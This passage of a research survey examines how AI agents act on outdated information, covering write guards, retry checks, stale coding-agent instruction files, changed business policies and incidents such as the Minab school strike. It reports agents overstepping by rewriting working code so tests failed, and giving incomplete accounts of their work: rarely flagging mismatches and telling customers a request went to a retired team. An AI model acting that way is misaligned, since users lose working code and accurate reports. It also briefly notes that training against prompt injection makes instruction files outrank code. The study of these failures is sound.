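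A last-moment lookup can therefore remove most of the risk, provided the write follows almost immediately. In these trials, the software checked and wrote in less than a millisecond. An agent that has to read the new result and decide how to act would leave a longer gap between the lookup and the write. The guards' delays were also typically below a millisecond, so speed is little reason to leave them out.

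### Conditions that nobody listed

A condition check protects only against the problems its designers thought of. Zheng and colleagues tested five problems that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval or a newer snapshot that someone had already promoted. The condition check missed all five in every trial. The global and version checks stopped the three that changed the record itself. They missed the other two, a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete and a used-up quota, because those changes were in other tables.

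A version check is a sensible default when a mistake would be serious and the conditions aren't fully known. It stops some safe actions, but it can catch changes to the record that nobody anticipated.

The shop's refund window has the same weakness as the quota. The window is stored in the settings table, while the refund changes the customer's order, so a guard that checks only the order will approve the refund even if the window has just changed.

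Adding the other table to the check may not be enough. In the file example, Zheng and colleagues allowed the deletion only if nothing else referred to the file. This worked when the new reference was already in the database. But when another program was still adding the reference, the deletion could rely on a view of the database from just before the reference appeared, and all 100 deletions in that trial were unsafe. When the researchers made both programs lock the file's record before doing their work, no unsafe deletions occurred. The shop could likewise make both the refund and any change to the window briefly lock the same record.

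Preventing an agent from acting on an expired result is harder when the information is in a different system from the one the agent is changing. In one set of trials, the software checked permission in a separate service before writing to the database, and 9.1% of writes were unsafe because somebody withdrew permission between the check and the write. Lyu and colleagues recommend that the system carrying out the action also check the current version of any outside rule, or hold a reservation that keeps the rule from changing. If neither is possible, they advise blocking irreversible actions.

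### Why the software should record the version

A version check works only if it uses the version number of the data the agent read. An operator can ask the model to include that number in its request, or have the surrounding software record it when the agent reads the data. Zheng and colleagues compared these methods on 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models. They found that 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model supplied the number, and none did when the software supplied it.

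The errors came from models that miscopied the version number. For example, a model might read version 17 but write "18" in its request. If the snapshot then fails validation, the record moves to version 18, which matches the request, so the database allows the promotion even though the record has changed. Phi-4-mini miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the number correctly, and their unsafe-write rates were no higher than 1.1%.

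Larger models would probably copy short numbers more reliably, but the software already has the exact value, so asking a model to repeat it only adds a chance of error. Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that newer models aren't always better at exact copying. GPT-5.1 scored 48.5% on their test, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5, and most of GPT-5.1's additional failures involved altered or missing values.

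After a guard blocks an action, the agent needs to know why. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations in cases where retrying was always unsafe. When the models were told only that the version had changed, and could see only a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried 48.2% of the time. Showing them the current record reduced this to 26.6%. Also telling them that a required condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. The guard still has to check every new attempt, because even the clearest message didn't prevent every unsafe retry.

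### Actions that succeeded but returned an error

An agent's own action can also make its last reading out of date. Suppose the refund agent sees that a customer hasn't received a refund, sends the payment and gets a timeout error. The payment may have gone through without the confirmation reaching the agent. If it did, and the agent relies on its earlier reading and tries again, the customer gets two refunds.

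*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a method called verify-before-retry. After an error that leaves the outcome unclear, the software waits briefly and checks whether the action has already taken effect. If it has, the software reports success. If it hasn't, the software retries the action. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again, up to a set limit.

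The check has to cover the whole result. For example, an invoice record may exist but lack the amount, so checking only that the record exists would miss an incomplete action.

The researchers tested the method in a simulator on two tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice. At the highest error level, the method reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. The share of successful runs rose from 64% to 100% on the customer task, which required the agent to send exactly one welcome message. It rose only from 96% to 100% on the invoice task, because most runs reached the right final result even when they repeated an action. Checking only the final result would have missed those duplicates.

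In a separate trial, checking appeared to matter more than retrying. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for one that checked and then retried if necessary, and 58% for one that always retried without checking. With only 25 runs per setting in the main test, the first two figures are too close to rank those methods. The comparison also favours checking because the researchers told the basic agent to retry without checking, and many agents might be more careful without that instruction.

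The check itself can return old information. Some systems keep several copies of their data, and a new payment may take a moment to appear in all of them. An agent that checks a slower copy could conclude that the payment failed and send it again. Mansoor and colleagues therefore also give each action an idempotency key, a code that stays the same when the software retries the action. If the payment service supports these keys, it recognises the second request as a repeat and doesn't pay twice.

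## Instruction files and policy documents that no longer match practice

A model receives a line in an instruction file, or a policy in the agent's main prompt, as something to obey, whereas it receives a passage from a document index as information that may help with a question. If the line or policy is out of date, the model is therefore being told to follow a false description.

Suppose a software team's programs report progress with a command called print, and someone writes "Use print() for progress messages" in CLAUDE.md. The line describes the code as it was that day, but it is worded as an instruction. When the team switches to a logging library, the line no longer matches the code, but it remains in the file as an instruction to use print().

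*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, handle instruction files. Both put the file in a user message, the part of the context that normally holds a person's requests. Claude Code adds that the model must follow the instructions "exactly as written". The code arrives later, as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that an attacker can't redirect an agent by hiding orders in a web page. As a result, an outdated line in the instruction file also ranks above the code it once described.

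### How often instruction files go out of date

Two figures are common in this discussion, and both are easy to misread.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, examined 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories (a repository stores a project's code and its history). They used DOCER, a checker that Treude had earlier helped build for README files and wikis. DOCER picks out anything in a file that looks like the name of a function, file or other piece of code. It then searches for that name in the current code and in the code from when the instruction file was first added. A name found only in the older code counts as stale.

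The checker flagged at least one stale reference in 82 repositories, or 23.0%. It flagged only 230 of 18,048 references in total, and half of the affected repositories had just one. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the 230 and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms and six unclear. The checker also misses some stale references because it ignores those added in later edits. Treude and Baltes therefore present 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise rate.

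*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found AI configuration files in only 217 of them. Of the files whose history the study traced, 73.8% never changed after someone added them. The records ran from January 2025 to February 2026, so some files had existed for only a few weeks. An unedited file may also still be correct.

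Skill files, which hold procedures that a coding agent loads when a task needs them, get somewhat more attention. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of 7,959 public skill files were later revised. The true share is probably higher, because they counted files as unrevised when they couldn't copy the repository in time.

Instruction files also become outdated in busy projects. Xu and Wu describe a skill file at Supabase, a database company, that still listed version 18 of a web library for 13 days after the team had moved the company's dashboard to version 19. In the Codex CLI repository, an AGENTS.md file included an instruction for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed.

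### Agents that notice the conflict and follow the file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to test what agents do with a stale instruction file. In each project, the file required one set of conventions and all the existing code used another. To add the requested feature, an agent had to choose between the two four or five times, such as when deciding how to report progress or store amounts of money. For each kind of choice, the styles required by the file and used in the code were swapped in some projects, so a model's general tendency to use one style couldn't determine the result.

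Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each did every project four times, twice with an extra sentence of instruction and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code. Unlike the poisoning rate for retrieved documents, the 90.1% figure covers cases where the current answer was readily visible in the same project.

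Claude Code mentioned the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the existing code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the current code were at fault. Noticing the conflict seems to have done little to stop it from following outdated instructions, as with the model that labelled medical documents as superseded and still followed them.

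Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 replies. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration, where the wrong convention can change how a program behaves. In an earlier study, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), agents followed a written standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials. When the researchers reversed the test so that the standard demanded worse code, agents still followed it, dividing money into floating-point numbers that can introduce rounding errors.

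Mohammadi and colleagues also found that agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard was correct, 33% when there was no standard and they had only the code to go by, and 0% when the standard was wrong. Leaving an outdated convention in the file was therefore worse than deleting it.

### One sentence that puts the code first

In their experiment, Xu and Wu put the extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. They used it to instruct the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

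With the sentence in place, the share of choices matching the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing modules, and the share of runs that passed their tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, which gives a team a list of lines to correct.

According to Xu and Wu, the agents originally followed the stale file because it had the standing of an instruction. The result fits that explanation, because the added sentence is also an instruction and covers this exact conflict. A more direct test would be to deliver the same stale file as tool output and see whether agents still followed it, but the experiment didn't include this.

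The sentence is wrong when the file is right and the code is out of date. Suppose a team decides to store money in whole cents instead of floating-point numbers. It adds the rule to CLAUDE.md first, then converts the old modules over the next three months. During that time most of the code breaks the rule, so an agent following the sentence would write more of the code the team is trying to remove. A new security rule that older modules violate would have the same problem.

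Xu and Wu couldn't observe this harm, because the file was outdated rather than the code in all 40 projects. In the 39 trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, the code was at fault. The written standard required whole cents, but the code used floating-point division. Agents followed the standard and wrote better code. With the precedence sentence, they would probably have followed the existing code instead.

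A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the share of conflicts in which the file is the outdated side, and assume that agents obey the file, or the sentence, equally often whichever side is right. The share of correct choices is then

$$0.042\,p + 0.901\,(1-p)$$

without the sentence, and

$$0.914\,p + x\,(1-p)$$

with it, where $x$ is the share of choices that still follow the file and can't exceed 0.086. The two are equal when $p$ is about one half. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the sentence helps a team whose files are usually behind its code, and hurts one that writes its rules down before applying them. Neither study measured $p$. A team in the middle of a conversion could write in the project file that a particular rule holds even where existing code breaks it, though nobody has tested how agents would weigh that line against the sentence.

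### Three stale lines from real projects

Constructed conflicts show what agents do when a file and the code disagree about style. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, looked instead at three stale lines that maintainers of active projects had written. Each named a folder or file that had since moved:

- a command for running one group of tests in pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code
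- the steps for adding a component to a project called aghub
- the location of some code in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models.

People had edited the three files 2, 4 and 13 times since the moves without fixing the lines, so a recent edit doesn't show that a file is current.

The researchers gave 22 small bugs to Claude Code, running on either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. They ran each task with the line left stale, corrected or removed, 732 runs in total. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

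| Line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The difference came mostly from the tasks. Every fix to pyflow ends with running the tests, so nearly every run reached the outdated command. No task in cog needed the file named in the stale line, and no agent looked for it.

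Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever test command the instruction file gave, but the stale command interfered with their testing. It pointed to a test folder that no longer existed, so it found no tests and stopped with an error. The agents had passed its output through a second program to shorten it, so the system reported that program's success instead of the error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. This happened in none of the 40 runs with the corrected command.

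Sonnet also made more tool calls with the stale test command, 7.8 per run compared with 5.8 without it. Mehtiyev and colleagues call this result exploratory because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference, and neither of the other two lines had a detectable effect on the number of calls. Two extra calls add little to one run, but every later session that needs the command may repeat them, and fixing it takes only a one-line edit.

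No agent made that edit in any of the 732 runs. The task was to fix a bug, so the agents weren't disobeying anyone. When the line was stale, agents used an outdated path in 133 runs. They found the current path in 130 of those runs, but they mentioned the mismatch in the final reply in only 21 and never suggested correcting the file. The maintainer therefore usually gets a working fix without learning that the line is stale.

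Removing the line was less effective than correcting it. In aghub, some agents guessed the old folder from the way the code was organised. In pyflow, deleting the command didn't reduce Sonnet's calls, which stayed at 7.8 per run because it had to find the right test command itself.

### Why one study found bad code and the other didn't

Stale files changed the code in one experiment but barely affected task success in the other. The model alone doesn't explain the difference, since both experiments included Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and the content of the stale lines is the more likely reason.

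When an instruction file gives a path that no longer exists, the agent gets an error or an empty result, so it searches the project and finds the new location. An outdated convention causes no error, because code that uses print runs just as well as code that uses logging. Nothing in the agent's work prompts it to switch to the current practice, so the outdated style ends up in the finished code.

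The two kinds of line therefore also need different measurements. Counting fixed bugs would not have revealed the pyflow problem, and in four of the pyflow tasks even the finished patches were identical in all 15 of Sonnet's runs. The bugs were small, and the researchers had planted most of them, so a wasted check might do more damage in harder work, where the first fix is more often wrong.

It is unknown whether the precedence sentence would help with a stale path. The sentence is about conventions, and an agent that has just read "no tests ran" already has a reason to look elsewhere.

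### What automatic checkers miss

A script can easily test whether each path in an instruction file still exists, but deciding whether a missing path is a mistake takes more judgment, since the file may mention an old folder only to say that it was removed. When Mehtiyev and colleagues searched for stale lines, they had two coding agents review each path their script flagged to check whether the file still presented it as current. They suggest that the software running an agent could flag missing paths when it loads the file and treat a test run with no tests as a failure, but they didn't evaluate either measure.

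Checks for missing names can't catch most outdated conventions. If a project no longer follows the instruction "Use print() for progress messages", such a check won't flag it, because the print() function still exists in Python. DOCER also can't judge a claim about how the parts of a system fit together unless the claim mentions something that no longer exists.

Another approach is to watch for code that changes while its documentation doesn't. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a detector that does this, built for a multiplayer simulation with about 108,000 lines of code. The project had 34 specification documents that agents consulted and a list of which code files belonged to each part of the system. At the start of a session, the detector reads the recent code changes. If files in one part have changed but the matching specification hasn't, it adds a warning to the agent's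 context.

The detector compares the timing of edits, not their content. It would warn about a code change that leaves the specification correct, such as a faster version of the same calculation. It would not warn if somebody fixed a typo in the specification but left an outdated paragraph in place, or if the list of files was itself out of date. Vasilopoulos suggests, as future work, comparing the content of specifications with the changed code.

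Outdated specifications caused errors at least twice during the project. In one case, a document still described how the game had stored characters' combat statistics before a redesign, and an agent connected the damage calculation to the old system. The code looked correct, and the fault appeared only in testing. Keeping the documents current took one to two hours a week, including a full review every two weeks. One developer did all of this on one project and didn't measure how many outdated passages the detector caught.

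### Rules to obey and descriptions to check

Xu and Wu distinguish rules from descriptions, which instruction files tend to mix. An agent should follow a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit" even if the project's history shows people skipping the tests. Anyone can check a description such as "We use print for progress messages" against the code. Xu and Wu suggest that model developers train models to make this check, which would avoid the need for a blanket sentence about which source takes precedence.

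A line's wording doesn't always show whether it is a description or a rule. "Use print()" could describe a habit or state a decision. One practical test is to ask what would make the line wrong. If a change to the code would, the line is a description, and software or an agent can check for that change. A line that only a person's decision could make wrong is a rule, and someone with authority over it, such as a named owner, has to say whether it still holds.

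A shop's refund policy consists mostly of rules, such as a 14-day limit set by the manager. If staff kept granting refunds after 30 days out of habit, an agent that followed their practice instead of the written policy would repeat their mistake. But the policy may also list the form a customer needs or the team that handles damaged goods, and those details can be checked against the current forms and teams.

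### Business policies that change

Evidence on changed business policies is more limited than evidence on coding. The experiments use simulated companies, and only one experiment described here follows an agent through a series of policy changes.

That experiment comes from *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), which created a fictional airline with more than 10,000 internal documents and chats. An AI system called the builder read them and produced a customer-support agent. New documents then arrived in five rounds, some changing existing rules, and the builder had to update the agent each time without a list of what had changed. Simulated customers brought 311 requests, and software checked whether each one ended with the correct actions and records. Six models served as the builder, and each built six designs. The finished agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

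The table shows the percentage of requests that the agents handled correctly, depending on whether the relevant rule was new, unchanged or changed.

| How the agent stored and found policies | New | Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A graph of linked rules | 59 | 53 | 55 |
| Rewritten notes, read with file commands | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| Rewritten policies placed in prompts | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Original documents, read with file commands | 56 | 52 | 45 |
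| Rewritten notes in a search index | 49 | 45 | 46 |
| Original documents in a search index | 47 | 41 | 34 |

Agents that worked from the original documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones. For agents with rewritten policies, the drop was at most seven points. Devanathan and colleagues attribute this to the original collection keeping old policies beside new ones, whereas a rewrite replaces the old rule. But the researchers tested changed and new rules with different requests and ran each combination of builder and design only once, so the smaller gaps may not mean much. Scores were also low because agents often had the right rule but didn't ask the customer for a detail they needed to apply it.

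A few outdated versions of a rule did little harm. On one request about a hotel refund, agents that held three or four outdated versions of the rule succeeded in all 14 attempts. Among requests for which the agent had every rule it needed, success fell from about 70% to about a third when the agent also held six or more outdated versions.

Devanathan and colleagues also tested smaller collections of 22 to 60 documents for a different fictional company. Adding old drafts that contradicted current policy didn't reduce accuracy, because most builders read everything and discarded the drafts. But each draft carried a date or label, and the researchers warn that real contradictions often have neither.

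Removing a current rule did much more damage. In one case, the researchers deleted the clause that said which team handled exports of audit logs. The right response was to leave the team blank or pass the request to a person. The agents from six of the seven builders failed every such request. They sent it to a team named only in a retired note marked as no longer applicable, and told the customer they had done so. When a company withdraws a rule without replacing it, the old text can become the only answer an agent finds.

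Companies often change a policy by adding amendments, which leaves the agent to work out the current policy. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of task in *When Context Changes*, using purchasing and scheduling decisions whose constraints changed partway through. Four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, even with the earlier constraints still in the context. Strong models often failed when the history was much longer. After logs of 2,048 operations, such as movements of goods in a warehouse, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly reported the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the current state directly. The logs weren't policies, but the result suggests giving an agent one consolidated policy rather than a long chain of amendments.

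Some developers train a policy into the model so that the prompt doesn't have to include it, but this makes the policy harder to change later. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) and *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) both include tests in which the prompt overrides part of a policy the model has already learned. The second paper reports that, on small artificial tasks, its training method handled these overrides better than the alternatives tested.

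Agents also follow a written policy that doesn't say what the business means. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline policy that offers compensation for a delay only if the customer also wants to change or cancel the flight, although the airline intended to compensate anyone delayed. Existing memory methods almost never corrected this kind of error. A method that recorded a developer's feedback during testing closed up to 82% of the gap between the agent and one given human-written clarifications. These policies were faulty from the start, not outdated, but an agent that obeys a badly worded rule will probably obey an outdated one too.

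Software can look for conflicts between a company's documents before an agent reads them. *CLASH* (2026) uses language models to find contradictions in collections of policies, and people then check the results. It found five genuine conflicts in two organisations, including two policies that required different forms for the same discrimination report. Such a tool can't identify which policy is current, and it misses an outdated policy that no other document contradicts.

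An agent's copy of a policy can go stale even when everyone follows procedure. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution whose compliance staff dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The agent kept requiring the check because the new text needed approval before it could enter the agent's document store. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The institution kept the approval step, but it now sends affected cases to a person while a change awaits approval.

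## Incidents traced to outdated information

Errors are harder to trace to outdated information in real incidents than in experiments, where researchers plant the outdated document and so know which errors it caused. Investigators of real incidents have to rely on logs and interviews, which are often available only to the company or government involved. There is good evidence that somebody relied on outdated information in two incidents from 2026, one at Amazon and one in the US military. Two older cases, in which chatbots gave the public wrong rules, look similar, but nobody has shown that old text caused either of them.

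### Advice from an old wiki at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon disclosed that one of its engineers had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred" from an outdated internal wiki. The mistake led to one of several recent faults in Amazon's shopping website and app.

The company was responding to a Financial Times story, which Roytburg (2026) summarises along with related CNBC reporting in the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Four serious incidents hit the shopping site in one week. In the worst, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices and account details for six hours. The Financial Times had also seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the incidents. The earlier one named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and somebody removed those words before the meeting.

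| Point in dispute | Financial Times and CNBC, according to Roytburg | Amazon's statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part | A draft listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Connection between incidents | The draft described a pattern | The incidents were separate and unrelated |
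| New checks | A senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical systems | Engineers using AI tools face no new approval requirements |

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The draft covered several months, while Amazon's statement covers about a week. Code can also be AI-assisted without being AI-written, as when an engineer writes it by hand on an AI tool's advice. The deletion could mean that somebody corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassing finding, and the two versions alone don't show which.

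No source attributes the six-hour outage to the old wiki. The headline of Roytburg's article links the wiki to the site crashing, but neither the article nor Amazon identifies which incident involved the AI tool.

Amazon also calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let one engineer's error spread too far. This explains why the damage was so large, but not why the engineer made the error. The engineer might have received good advice if the wiki had been current, and better safeguards would have reduced the harm from the bad advice.

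The engineer could have checked the advice before following it, and whoever looked after the wiki could have corrected or removed the page. Roytburg quotes Amazon as saying that "an agent" inferred the advice, whereas the wording on Amazon's page is now "an AI tool". In both versions, the software only gave advice and a person acted on it.

Amazon describes the wiki as outdated, but "inferred" could mean either that the page contained the bad advice or that the tool drew a wrong conclusion from it. Amazon's statement doesn't give the page's subject or age, or the size of the fault that followed.

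It is fairly certain that the incident happened, because a company has little reason to make up a story about neglecting its own wiki. The details need more caution, because blaming an old document suits a company that sells AI tools and wants its own engineers to use them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had set the target's coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school building as a military target.

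The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images reviewed by the newspaper show that a fence went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, separating it from the base. Other images show that the watchtowers had gone and the school had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. It was still inside the same outer wall as the base, according to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The label may have been wrong for about ten years, although it isn't clear exactly when the school opened.

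Other news organisations found their own sources for the use of outdated data. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026), a Reuters story, cited two sources. CNN cited two people briefed on the findings, in a story KSL published as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, also reported a probable intelligence error. The basic explanation is therefore well supported, but all of these sources were anonymous and most were describing the same unfinished investigation.

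Death tolls differ:

- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that the strike killed 150 students, as Ali and Stewart reported.
- Iranian officials gave The New York Times a figure of at least 175 people, most of them children.
- Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to CNN.
- A legal analysis, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, puts the toll at 165 or more, counting pupils, teachers and parents.
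- In late November, O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article, gave 156 civilians, including 120 children.

Human Rights Watch staff reviewed lists of the dead for *Iran*, a statement on the preliminary findings, and matched some names with those on body bags and caskets. The matches support the lists but don't establish the total number of deaths.

### A correction that never reached the database

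At least one person seems to have noticed the school years earlier. According to the fullest account, from the Los Angeles Times by way of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. People then reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

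That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing problems with the system.

In March, investigators didn't yet know whether the DIA had newer information than it had sent. If the DIA had corrected its own database, Central Command would have been using an outdated copy. The Los Angeles Times account suggests instead that the database itself was outdated, because the official entry was wrong. The correct information was in a tool that the database didn't draw on.

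Old photographs don't fully explain the mistake either. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The fence was there by 2016, so the images should have shown it. The larger failure may have been that nobody used them to correct the entry.

CNN reported a further failure in July, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software. One source also said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, but the findings had not reached the database. This matches the Los Angeles Times account, though the two newsrooms may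 have shared some sources.

The commanders apparently never saw the note about this building. Officials did receive the warnings but ignored them. The warnings covered only the age of the intelligence and didn't identify the building as a school, so people in a hurry could easily dismiss them.

The military would have needed a rule that blocked a strike unless someone had recently confirmed what the building was. The software reportedly gave a warning that officials could bypass. A commit guard that compared the strike plan with the target database wouldn't have helped, because the entry hadn't changed.

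### The people who could have caught it

Many people had a chance to notice the school. Officers at Central Command are responsible for checking what they receive from the DIA, according to The New York Times. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are also supposed to update it with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The newspaper's sources said these checks sometimes don't happen in the opening days of a war.

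Albergotti (2026) describes the usual targeting process in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Planners add a fixed site such as the Minab base to a target list long before a war, and military lawyers examine the list. In the one or two days before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this comparison for the Minab strike.

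An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear from The Decoder's account whether anyone started it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the military had let its targeting profession wither for two decades while it concentrated on counterterrorism.

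The check could have relied on public sources. Archived copies of the school's website exist, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Looking up the location on a public map might have raised a doubt, and some targeting experts now hope software will do such checks automatically. The software would have to pass any mismatch to a person, since public maps also go out of date.

The US military had fewer people working to prevent civilian deaths than it once did. Allam reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) that a programme begun in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Zhang reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026) that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Turse reported in *Hegseth's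 War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) that the Pentagon had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. They were speaking about US operations in general, so their claim doesn't show that the missing staff would have spotted the school in Minab.

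### The dispute over AI's role

US forces used AI heavily on the day of the strike. Their main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield. A Pentagon official said in a speech that Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents.

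Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account includes evidence that Claude selected the school.

Officials told The New York Times that new technology probably didn't cause the mistake, which they described as a common human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets and that this base had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because it can search far more information than a human reviewer.

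The opposing argument holds even if AI didn't choose the school. In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal researcher Natali Gbele points out that software which combines many sources can quickly spread an outdated label through the whole targeting process. People may also trust a label more when a computer presents it, a tendency called automation bias. Gbele's argument is conditional because the public doesn't know what Maven showed the people who approved this strike.

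Speed may have mattered as well. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. That figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people worked at once and had prepared fixed targets in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether targets are legitimate. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

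O'Connor also refers to media reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The public evidence is weakest for over-reliance on AI. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained by hand, and it was wrong before the military began using Claude. AI may have helped commanders plan so many strikes that they skipped checks, but showing that would require records of who reviewed this target, for how long, and what the software displayed.

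Outdated information caused the same kind of mistake long before AI agents existed. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were "spread thin".

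### An investigation that remains unpublished

The Pentagon hasn't released its findings. Its investigators had begun interviewing service members by the spring, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

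In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been almost complete for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November. This account of Bloomberg's reporting comes second-hand from *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), published by Crust News, an openly partisan outlet. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

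There is strong evidence that the school was hit because of outdated information, but weaker evidence about why nobody corrected it. The full investigation could confirm or refute the claims about the 2019 note and the ignored warnings.

### Two chatbots that gave wrong rules

In a well-known case, Air Canada had to pay for a wrong answer its chatbot gave. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. The answer linked to a page on Air Canada's website that ruled out applications after travel.

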